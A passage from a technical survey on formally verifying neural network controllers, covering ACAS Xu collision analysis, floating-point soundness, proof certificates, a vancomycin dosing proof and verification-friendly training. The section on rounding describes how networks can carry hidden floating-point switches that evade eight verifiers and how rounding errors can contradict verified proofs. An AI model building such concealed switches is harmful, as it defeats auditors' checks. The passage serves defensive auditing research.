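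That system advises pilots to climb or descend, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of these networks, each with 270 ReLU neurons, for an intruder in level flight, using an envelope from earlier work. The analysis ignores moments when the network advises "clear of conflict". The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe for unlimited time, and each proof took about 20 minutes. For "do not climb", the straight pieces alone produced false alarms, so the proof needed the exact check. The other six networks are unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one case, a pilot who has been told to climb is then told to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. A partial analysis of intruders that climb or descend found counterexamples even for the two networks proved safe for level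 flight.

Another of their controllers steers an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of the state space. The main limitation is that someone must first supply a proved envelope. A strict envelope can also reject a safe network, so a counterexample needs a further check to establish that the controller causes a crash.

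### ACAS Xu in closed loop

The ACAS Xu networks, which advise turns rather than climbs, had been the standard open-loop test for years when Bak and Tran asked whether they prevent collisions. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with its advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight ahead.

They searched backwards from the collisions. Running a neural network in reverse is hard, because many different inputs lead to the same output, but running the aircraft in reverse is easy once the advisory is known. So the search guesses the advisory first and checks the guess afterwards:

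1. Start with all states in which the aircraft are in a near mid-air collision.
2. For each of the five advisories, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Divide those earlier states into small cells, and round all the states in a cell to the same network input. Run the network once per cell, and discard the cell if the network would have given a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the cells that remain.

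If no cells remain, no encounter can end in a collision. If the search traces a collision back to a state in which an encounter could begin, that path is a candidate for a real failure. Rounding makes the network's advisory constant in each cell, so the search needs no relaxation of the network. Because the rounded system differs slightly from the original, Bak and Tran replayed each candidate without rounding, and used finer cells if the collision disappeared. They eventually found encounters in which the original networks also fail.

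In one encounter, listed second by second, a faster intruder approaches from almost directly behind. Sixteen seconds before the two aircraft reach the same altitude, the intruder is 4,208 feet away and the network advises a weak right turn. The network repeats this advice every second until seven seconds are left, when it switches to a strong right turn at a distance of 2,306 feet. With five seconds left, the distance is 1,787 feet, 274 feet less than a second earlier. At that rate it will be about 420 feet when the altitudes match, below the 500-foot limit.

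The network advises a turn at every one of these steps, so checking a property like "never advise carrying on when the intruder is close" would not expose the failure. The turns as a whole fail because they don't create enough distance in time. Random testing would probably miss this too, since Bak and Tran's simulations with changing altitude rarely produced a collision. The search didn't have to come across a rare collision by chance because it started from the collisions.

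Teuber and colleagues object that methods of this kind analyse only a surrogate of the real system. A replayed collision is still evidence about the original networks, but a proof that the rounded system is safe would cover the original only if the aircraft also rounded its sensor readings before using them.

### What no algorithm can decide

Systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as an aircraft that follows one of five advisories, are called hybrid systems. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it will ever reach a given state. A ReLU controller with a trivial plant is enough to show why. If the plant only stores the controller's output as the next state, so that x′ = π(x), the controller can be a network built to run a computer program.

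Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two counters suffice for any program, if it can add one, subtract one and test for zero. Store a counter with the value a as the number x = 2⁻ᵃ. Adding one to the counter halves x, subtracting one doubles it, and the test for zero is

ReLU(2x − 1)

which is 1 if the counter is at zero (x = 1) and 0 if it is higher (x ≤ ½). Further state variables, each 0 or 1, record which line of the program comes next. To apply an instruction only on its own line, the network computes ReLU(z + s − 1), which equals z if the line's variable s is 1 and equals 0 if s is 0, for any z between 0 and 1. The loop then reaches the state for "finished" exactly when the program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

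The result concerns exact answers over unlimited time. If time is limited to T steps and the plant is piecewise-linear, the whole run is a network T times as deep, and the complete methods for ReLU networks apply to it. The construction also needs a state of unlimited precision, which no physical machine has. After a thousand additions it stores a counter as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which even slight sensor noise would erase.

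Even when safety must hold for unlimited time, a verifier can still succeed on a particular system. It may find a collision, or a person may supply a certificate, which can be a Lyapunov function, a barrier function or an envelope. No algorithm can find a suitable certificate for every safe system, but checking one is much easier. According to Teuber and colleagues, it is decidable whether a piecewise polynomial network, such as any ReLU network, stays inside a given envelope.

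## Does a proof hold for the controller that is deployed?

The proofs described so far concern a network that computes with exact numbers and a plant that follows its equations. A deployed controller rounds its results, and no equations perfectly describe the machine it controls. The proof itself comes from a program, which may have bugs.

### Rounding

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which rounding breaks a property. In exact arithmetic, the activation function softsign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Just above 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000019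 apart, so the computer rounds the denominator up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381, which makes the quotient too small.

Errors of this size matter only if a property holds with almost no margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such cases. They trained image classifiers and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the mixed-integer encoding, to prove that a classifier keeps its answer when the pixels change slightly. They then looked for pictures that contradict the proof:

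1. Darken a picture until the verifier can only just prove the property, so that a further change in brightness of one ten-millionth makes the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change to the pixels that comes closest to changing the answer.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the result, staying within the permitted range, until rounding errors tip the answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the network's layers. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast algorithm with unusually large rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

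CROWN, an incomplete verifier, could not prove the property for any of the darkened digits, because its bounds are too loose for so small a margin. Loose bounds don't prevent false proofs, though, when someone chooses the weights to exploit rounding errors. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that stays off in exact arithmetic, but with a margin of zero. CROWN "proved" that the neuron never switches on, but rounding errors switched it on.

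A controller with a few hundred neurons performs far fewer operations than an image classifier, so its rounding errors should usually be smaller. An engineer can allow for them by proving a slightly stricter property, but Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing. The margin must cover a proved bound on the error, which depends on how the deployed program does its arithmetic. Controllers that choose between discrete actions need particular care because a tiny error can change the choice. In ACAS Xu, for example, this can happen when the scores of two advisories are nearly equal.

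### The order of the additions

Some verifiers allow for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this can still fail if the deployed program adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. Take the sum of 512 ones, plus 2⁵³, minus 2⁵³, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Added from left to right, the result is 512, which is correct. If 2⁵³ comes first, each added 1 is lost to rounding, because the format has no number between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves 0. A verifier that computes its bounds from left to right gets 512 for both and misses the 0.

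The order in a real program depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs it handles at once. Szász and colleagues used sums like this one as hidden switches in a digit classifier. Depending on the sum's result, the classifier either labelled 98.11% of test images correctly or, by design, mislabelled nearly all of them. One version, run in PyTorch on a GPU, labelled 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

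They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations against four such networks. Every verifier missed the same two networks. One behaves differently in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The other contains the sum of 512 ones, and its switch did not trigger in any of the environments they tried.

Ordinary controllers have no weights like 2⁵³, so these results don't show that they misbehave. The results matter most to an auditor who receives a network from an untrusted source. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they say bound propagation is safe only when it uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed program, and that order is fixed. A controller on one small processor can meet this condition more easily than one on a GPU.

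Another option is coarser arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes any error, so every implementation gives the same answer. If the program also rounds its sensor readings, as in Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu, an engineer can run it on every possible input.

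One could also verify the deployed code directly. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test programs in C with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, the wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

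### When a counterexample is genuine

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a counterexample. Suppose the property is that the toy controller's force, which is −2x in this range, never drops below −1 for x from 0 to 0.5. The property is true, but the force is exactly −1 at x = 0.5. If a judge accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the range to allow for rounding, a tool can submit x = 0.50005, where the force is −1.0001. One tool has then correctly proved the property while another has an accepted counterexample to it.

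Earlier rounds of VNN-COMP had a tolerance of this kind. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly. They ran it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and judged the output as follows:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
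- If the output violates the property only when the judge allows a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.

The reference program also rounds, so borderline cases remain. Its output may violate a property that the exact network satisfies, or the reverse. Fixing the software version makes the result repeatable, but another implementation could give a different answer, so the run on the deployed program is the one that matters to an auditor.

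### Catching a verifier's mistakes

Some benchmarks consist of problems whose answers the designers know in advance, because other tools may miss the counterexample that would expose a false proof. Of the 100 3-SAT networks mentioned earlier, half encode formulas with a solution and half encode formulas without one. All of them have a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, so they can't reveal bugs in code that handles other kinds of network.

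Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, hid counterexamples in a wider range of networks. They trained each network to be wrong by a small margin at a chosen point near the edge of each input set, and to be right on every other input that an attack algorithm could find. A larger margin would have made the chosen point easier for an attack to find. They kept only the counterexamples that much stronger attacks also failed to find, which left 206 in 26 networks.

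Three of the four verifiers they tested, in versions from 2023 and 2024, claimed false proofs:

- *α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT* "proved" false properties of two networks with average-pooling layers. Both tools rely on a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that two settings of such a layer were always equal and gave wrong bounds when they weren't. Its developers have since fixed the bug.
- *Marabou's* 2023 version "proved" all ten false properties of a tanh network and nearly all of those of two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the cause is unknown. The 2024 version made no such mistakes on the networks it supports.

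Average pooling is used mainly for images, but many controllers use tanh. The bug in auto_LiRPA also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

The 2026 competition included a smaller SoundnessBench with 60 problems. Across the whole main track, Agate had the most wrong answers, which its developer partly blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues also list 94 wrong answers for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple and 10 for ACT. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure unsoundness alone. Scoring tools against known answers is still an idea for future competitions.

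### Proofs that a small program can check

Proving a whole verifier correct would rule out such bugs, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls this close to infeasible for a mature tool. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) verified a model of one part of the verifier VERAPAK, the engine that divides up the input space. They proved that the model always finishes and is correct. The proof doesn't cover the interchangeable routines that examine each region of that space.

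The alternative is for the verifier to output evidence that a much simpler program can check. For a counterexample, the evidence is the input. For a proof, it can be a list of cases with a few multipliers for each. Take the claim that the toy controller never pushes with a force of −2.1 or lower. Each activation pattern turns the opposite claim into linear inequalities, and the multipliers combine them into a contradiction:

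| Neuron with input x | Neuron with input x − 1 | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | 0 ≤ −2.1 | 1 | 0 ≤ −2.1 |
| on | off | x ≤ 1 and −2x ≤ −2.1 | 2 and 1 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |
| on | on | −2 ≤ −2.1 | 1 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |
| off | on | x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ −1 | 1 and 1 | 0 ≤ −1 |

Mathematicians call such a set of multipliers a Farkas certificate. For inequalities of the form Ax ≤ b, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists three things to check: no multiplier is negative, every variable cancels when the multiplied inequalities are added together, and the right-hand side of that sum is negative. The checker must also confirm that the inequalities follow from the network's weights and that the cases cover every possibility, but it doesn't need to know how the verifier found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for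 ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions, so that the checker can use exact arithmetic even if the verifier rounded.

A checker is small enough to prove correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for neural networks that has been proved correct, written in a language that can both run the program and verify it. A certificate needs an entry for every case the verifier had to settle, so the certificate for a hard property can be very long. Many verifiers also save time by replacing the network with a simpler one that encloses its behaviour, but existing tools that produce certificates don't support this. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part certificate. One part shows that the simpler network has the property,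 and the other shows that the simpler network encloses the original. Requiring certificates from all tools is a long-term goal of the competition.

Exact certificates solve the problem of trusting the verifier, but they describe the network in exact arithmetic, so they do not account for rounding in the deployed controller.

### From network to patient: Vancomycert

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) connected a network verifier to a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written by people. Their controller gives the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its blood concentration is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. Every 12 hours, a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons chooses a dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

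The plant is a formula for the concentration that a dose D causes after time t:

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates it, and V is the volume the drug spreads through. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is proportional to the dose, so it equals gD for some constant g that depends on the patient. If kₐ = 2 and kₑ = 1, for example, g is 1/(2V).

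The network has to satisfy

c + g·f(c) ≤ C_safe

where c is the current concentration, f(c) is the dose that the network chooses, and C_safe is the highest safe concentration. This open-loop property is linear in c and the dose, so a network verifier can handle it.

It also guarantees that the closed loop stays within the limit for unlimited time. The proof assumes that the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. When a new dose arrives, every earlier dose is past its peak, so their combined concentration can only fall from c. The new dose adds at most g·f(c), so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, and the same argument then applies again. As in VerSAILLE, the network verifier never has to follow the plant over time.

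The tools fit together in four steps:

1. The researchers write the property once, in a specification language called Vehicle.
2. Vehicle turns it into queries for Marabou, which checks the network for all inputs in the stated ranges.
3. Vehicle also exports the property to the proof assistant Rocq.
4. In Rocq, the researchers prove that the property keeps the concentration safe for any number of doses.

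The proof is weakest at step 3. Rocq checks every line of the argument about doses but accepts the property of the network as an axiom, without evidence, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the conclusion without Rocq detecting it. Sirman and colleagues want Vehicle to pass on a certificate instead.

Marabou doesn't support strict inequalities, so the researchers had to change the property for concentrations within 1% of the limit, C_safe. There, the network must choose a dose below a small number ε, which the proof treats as no dose. For the proof to hold in use, the equipment that delivers the drug would also have to give none when the chosen dose is below ε.

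### What the property and the model leave out

The Vancomycert property limits only overdoses. A controller that gave every patient almost no drug would satisfy it and leave their infections untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because the network's purpose was to show that the method works.

The theorem's formula for later concentrations also includes only the doses that the controller gives. It omits any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug affects the first dose. The same argument would cover this drug if its concentration were already falling, but the theorem as stated does not.

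The plant model also treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, although more accurate models of vancomycin divide it into several. It assumes that the controller receives the exact concentration. If the sensor reads too low by an amount δ, the true concentration can exceed the limit by up to δ, unless the property allows for the error. The proof covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, so it doesn't apply to a patient with a fever of 41 °C. The machine would have to check its inputs while running and hand over to a person or a simpler controller if any input left the range covered by the proof.

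Translating a requirement for the verifier can also introduce mistakes. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. Engineers think in feet or degrees, but the network usually receives rescaled numbers. VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, describes violations, so engineers have to negate each property by hand. A requirement that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines in this format, which makes errors hard to spot. ONNX, the standard format for networks, defines some operations only loosely, so a verifier and a deployed program could interpret the same file differently.

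Some of these problems are becoming less severe. Vehicle lets users state a property in the original units and includes the rescaling in the specification. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict types, and every benchmark in that year's main track was available in this format. A working group is preparing a version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

### What the standards accept

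Even a flawless proof helps with certification only if the relevant standard accepts it as evidence. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reviews the situation in industrial control. IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process industries such as chemical plants and refineries, does not consider neural networks in safety functions, so it offers no criteria for accepting one, with or without a proof.

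Three newer documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. According to Fink and colleagues, these documents divide the work between three kinds of specialist. A safety engineer derives a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit such as a maximum temperature, and an expert in formal methods writes it in a form that a tool accepts. The three usually have to repeat the process several times.

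An example from CERN shows why the last step needs an expert. Engineers wanted to know whether the network that controls a cooling tower can ever choose a fan speed in a given range. Verifiers prove statements about all inputs, so the engineers had to ask whether the fan speed always stays outside that range. They hoped for a counterexample, an input for which the network chooses a speed in the range.

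The European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint technical report in 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, which Ladner and colleagues cite. Such a report can inform certification rules, but it doesn't require a certifier to accept a proof.

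## Can a controller be trained or built so that it is easier to audit?

Training can change how hard a controller is to verify, even if the network's size and shape stay the same. The yearly closed-loop competition includes a navigation task that measures this effect. A small robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must reach a square around the origin after six seconds, without touching an obstacle that covers 1 to 2 on both axes.

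Sasaki and colleagues describe two controllers for the task. Both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output, and both act every 0.2 seconds. One comes from standard reinforcement learning. The other comes from set-based training, which uses whole sets of states instead of single ones. The table shows how long each tool took to prove the property:

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
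| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | 32.6 s |

CORA could verify the standard controller only by splitting the problem repeatedly. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the other. (Immrax again solved the variant in which the controller acts continuously.)

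CORA's developers also invented the training method, which uses zonotopes, so CORA's 180-fold speed-up may come partly from the match between the two. CROWN-Reach, which encloses the network with linear bounds instead, had a sixfold speed-up. In the CORA developers' own tests on this task, the star-set tool NNV took 32 minutes to verify the set-trained controller and could not verify the standard one.

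A label such as "robust" is not evidence by itself, though. Of the two double-pendulum controllers in the competition, only the one labelled "more robust" failed its test, although it had to stay within tighter limits.

### Training on sets of states

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a common method that trains two networks side by side: the controller, and a critic that estimates the total reward to expect after an action. Standard training takes recorded states and shifts the controller's weights so that the critic's estimates rise. The set-based version has three steps:

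1. Surround each recorded state with a box of all the readings that a sensor error of up to ε could produce.
2. Carry the box through the controller as a zonotope, which gives a set of possible actions.
3. Shift the weights so that the action at the centre of the set earns more reward and the set gets narrower.

The critic's loss (the quantity that training reduces) has a term for each aim:

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln d

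where c is the centre of the critic's output set, y is the value it should have, d is the width of the set, and η determines how much width counts. A cheaper variant trains the critic in the ordinary way and penalises only the width of the action set.

The penalty applies to the width of the enclosure, which can exceed the width of the true range. For example, the earlier expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) equals z. For z between 1 and 3, its true range has a width of 2, but the usual zonotope runs from 0.5 to 3.5, a width of 3. A single neuron that is always on and outputs z computes the same function with an enclosure of width 2, so it has a lower loss. The penalty therefore favours networks that are easy to bound as well as networks that react little to sensor errors.

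Wendl and colleagues could verify their controllers for sensor errors up to nine times larger than they could for controllers trained in other ways. They also tested controllers trained on attacks, which are sensor errors chosen to do the most harm. These controllers withstood the kind of attack used in training, but CORA could guarantee no higher reward for them than for standard controllers.

The faster variant took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as standard reinforcement learning, and the full version took four to five times as long. The faster variant also produced the most cautious controllers. With one of these, a drone that moves only up and down reached its target height more slowly. When there is little or no sensor error, a cautious controller can receive less reward than a standard one.

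Training on bounds is better established in image recognition, where researchers call it certified training. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a box through the network and trains on the worst output that the resulting intervals allow. SABR does the same with a smaller box, which constrains the network less. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, compared these two with set-based training and with TRADES, which trains on attacks. They counted an image as proved if a single zonotope pass, without splitting, showed that small changes to the pixels can't make the answer wrong:

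| Training | Digits: correct | Digits: proved | Small photographs: correct | Small photographs: proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | 99.4% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| IBP | 97.8% | 95.6% | 46.5% | 36.8% |
| SABR | 97.9% | 92.8% | 54.2% | 40.0% |
| Set-based | 98.8% | 95.9% | 63.9% | 37.8% |

The TRADES networks withstood attacks best, but this fast method could prove nothing about them. Set-based training made proofs possible, but it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on digits and by 19 points on photographs.

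### Fewer unstable neurons

A designer can also target the neurons that a verifier has to split. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, compute a lower bound L and an upper bound U on each neuron's weighted sum, and add this term to the loss:

−tanh(1 + L·U)

If L and U have the same sign, the neuron is stable and the term is close to −1. If they have opposite signs, the term rises towards 1 as the bounds move away from zero. For example, the term is 0.76 when L = −1 and U = 2, and almost exactly −1 when L = 1 and U = 4.

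With a strong penalty, a digit classifier had 16% as many unstable neurons and took 1/65 of the time to verify, but its accuracy fell by one percentage point. Weaker penalties made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. For small photographs, verification was 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. In the harder of the two photograph settings, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%, while the share of images with a proof rose from 7.1% to 20.3%.

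*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent method that doesn't need bounds during training. It searches for a slightly altered copy of each image that changes the neurons' behaviour as much as possible, then penalises the difference. On the paper's largest digit classifier, with 1.9 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 46.3% of the properties for pixel changes of up to 0.2, compared with 1.5% after training with Xiao's loss. Accuracy was 99.0% instead of 99.3%. For changes of up to 0.3, α,β-CROWN proved none of the properties for either network, although about half the neurons were stable in the network trained with the newer method.

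These experiments used image classifiers. In a controller, there is a limit to how stable the neurons can usefully be. If every neuron were stable over all the states of interest, the controller would reduce to a single affine formula. The toy controller from earlier needs one neuron to switch at 0 so that it ignores drift to the left, and another to switch at 1 so that its force stops growing. Both methods therefore encourage stability only in a small neighbourhood of each training example. This should help most with proofs about small sets, but behavioural properties cover large ones.

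### Pruning

Removing parts of a network can help as much as stabilising its neurons. Xiao's team added the total size of all weights to the loss, which drives many weights to zero, and then deleted any that remained below 0.001. The average time to verify a digit fell from 2,970 seconds to 12, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. (They measured the first time on just 100 images and with a longer time limit, which exaggerates the gain.)

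They also removed neurons that were on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and replaced those that were off for fewer than 10% with a plain weighted sum. This roughly halved the time again. The rule is riskier for a controller. Emergencies may make up far less than 10% of its recorded states, so the rule could delete the neurons that respond to them.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) compares removing whole neurons with removing single weights. On unpruned networks of 896 neurons, complete verifiers mostly failed to solve the problems within ten minutes. Removing neurons helped every tool, and with some settings a tool could solve every problem. Removing weights helped only on small networks, and only when about 90% of them were removed. A likely reason is that a verifier never has to split a deleted neuron into cases, but may still have to split one that has lost only some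 of its weights.

As with a tree that imitates a network, the proof covers only the pruned or retrained version, so that version is the one to deploy. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) avoids this because it leaves the network unchanged. It simplifies each case during branch and bound by detecting neurons that become stable within that case.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

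For a closed-loop property, a designer can train the controller and its certificate at the same time. With g(x) again the state that follows x, a Lyapunov function V breaks its condition at x by

max(0, V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x))

Training can reduce this quantity by changing the controller, V or both. Li and colleagues name two ways to do so.

In counterexample-guided synthesis, training first removes the violations at a list of sample states. A verifier then checks all states in a box, and if it finds a violation, that state joins the list and training resumes. The toy controller, with the plant x′ = x + 0.5u, V = |x| and κ = 0.1, has no violation at samples between 0 and 2. But a verifier that checks the range from −1 to 2 can return x = −0.5, where the controller applies no force and V stays at 0.5 instead of falling to 0.45. More training could change the second neuron from ReLU(x − 1) to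 ReLU(−x). The force would then be −2x everywhere, which would bring the cart to 0 from either side.

Certified training instead reduces an upper bound on the violation over a whole box of states. The bound is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce it. Once the bound for a box is zero, the condition holds throughout the box, so the training calculation is also a proof. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses zonotopes to train and verify a barrier function at the same time. Either approach can fail, because the chosen networks may be unable to represent a suitable pair or the bounds may stay too loose.

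### Lattice networks

Some architectures make analysis easier whatever the weights are. A two-level lattice network stores its affine formulas explicitly. It arranges them in groups, takes the smallest value in each group and outputs the largest of these minimums. In this form, the toy controller is

u = max(min(0, −2x), −2)

A reader can see the three formulas 0, −2x and −2 directly. In the ReLU version, −2ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 1), the constant force of −2 appears only after some algebra. A verifier needed at least one split to prove u ≥ −2 in that version, but here the bound is obvious because −2 is one of the terms in the maximum.

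Upper limits are easy to prove in general. The output exceeds a limit only if every formula in some group exceeds it at the same state, and one linear program per group can check this. Lower limits are harder to prove because a violation needs at least one formula below the limit in every group, and the number of ways to choose one from each can grow exponentially.

Any continuous piecewise-affine function can take this form, but the lattice network has to store every affine formula it uses. A deep ReLU network can have far more formulas than neurons, so its lattice version may be enormous. Kaulen and colleagues list tllverifybench, a benchmark of lattice networks, among those in the 2025 verification competition.

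### Controllers made of lookup tables

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, replace weighted sums with small lookup tables. The controller first compares each sensor reading with a list of thresholds. With thresholds at 1, 2 and 3 metres, any reading between 2 and 3 becomes the bits 1, 1, 0. The bits then pass through the tables, each of which typically takes six bits and stores an output for each of the 64 combinations. Gradient descent can train the tables, and the trained controller compiles into a digital circuit for an FPGA, a chip with configurable logic. On five simulated bodies, including a humanoid, these controllers earned rewards competitive with those of ordinary networks.

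The thresholds divide the state space into boxes, or cells, and the action is constant in each. A verifier can look up that action without relaxing the network. The rounding is part of the deployed controller, unlike in Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu. The circuit also does no floating-point arithmetic, so its outputs don't depend on the order of additions.

### Repairing only the cells that fail

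A controller with a constant action in each cell can also be corrected without retraining. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses a failed proof to decide what to change. This is difficult because the action that makes an accident unavoidable may come long before the accident. In the braking example above, the car needed more than 10 metres to avoid a crash, so if a proof fails only when 3 metres are left, no action at that point can prevent one. Earlier repair methods that look one step ahead, including one for lattice controllers, must be given the states from which an accident is already unavoidable.

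ReachECO works this out as it goes:

1. Compute the reachable set step by step, splitting it into boxes at the cell boundaries.
2. If the action in some box may lead to an unsafe or hopeless state, try other actions there.
3. If none is safe, go back one step and look for an action that stays safe for one step longer. Repeat if necessary, and record any states found to be hopeless.
4. Choose one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements collected so far, keeping close to the original controller.
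5. Recompute the reachable set from the first step that the changes affect.

The repair becomes a small circuit that detects the changed cells and adds a correction to the output. The controller behaves as before outside those cells.

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always terminates, provided the solver in step 4 finds a valid choice whenever there is one. If ReachECO returns a controller, that controller is safe for the number of steps checked, or forever if the reachable set has stopped growing. As usual, this safety guarantee covers only the plant model. ReachECO may instead return "unknown". If it tries every possible action, it finds a repair whenever there is a safe controller that its enclosures can confirm, but in practice it tries only a few actions.

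| Task | Controllers certified | Time | Cells changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACC, hopeless states known | 5 of 5 | 2 s on average | 8.2% on average |
| ACC, hopeless states unknown | 5 of 5 | 19 s on average | 12.6% on average |
| Docking2D | 3 of 3 | 15 to 65 min | 0, 5 and 3,309 |
| Car2D | 1 of 1 | 42 s | 39 |

ACC is a cruise control task in which the car ahead drives at constant speed. The proofs hold for unlimited time and cover about 96% of the states in which the controlled car is within 100 metres of the car ahead, closing in, and still able to avoid a crash. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining the same controllers on the failures instead took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the cells. It also required knowing from which states a crash is unavoidable. A retraining method without this information produced no controller that was safe even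 in all simulated runs.

No tool solved the Docking2D spacecraft task in the 2026 competition. Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting region and followed the spacecraft until it docked, which took more than 850 steps, compared with 40 in the competition. Before its repair, the third controller broke the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs. Their result shows that a provably safe controller for the same spacecraft is possible, but it doesn't solve the competition's problem, which concerns a particular tanh network.

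Car2D is a variant of the navigation task with two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but its proof failed at the third step. All three tasks have few state variables, and the number of cells grows exponentially as variables are added. Kresse and colleagues regard larger systems as the main challenge.

### Easier to verify, but easier to understand?

Faster verification doesn't mean that a person can understand the controller. The two navigation controllers have about 4,600 weights and biases each, so the one that CORA verified 180 times faster takes just as long to read.

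Some of the training methods could also help people inspect a network. If fewer neurons switch near a given state, one affine formula applies to more of the states around it. In an experiment by Chu and colleagues, sparse weights made the picture of a coat readable. But the studies of stability and pruning measure time, accuracy and the number of unstable neurons, not whether people understand the resulting networks better.

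Lookup tables are the clearest case of a controller that is easy to verify and hard to read. Kresse and Lampert call the wiring of their controllers interpretable because it is sparse enough to show which input values influence an action, but it doesn't show how those values determine the action. One docking controller has more than 330 million cells, since the 3,309 that ReachECO changed were less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. A verifier only has to visit the cells that the spacecraft can reach, but a person who wanted the whole rule would have to find a pattern in the table, and every repair adds exceptions to that pattern.

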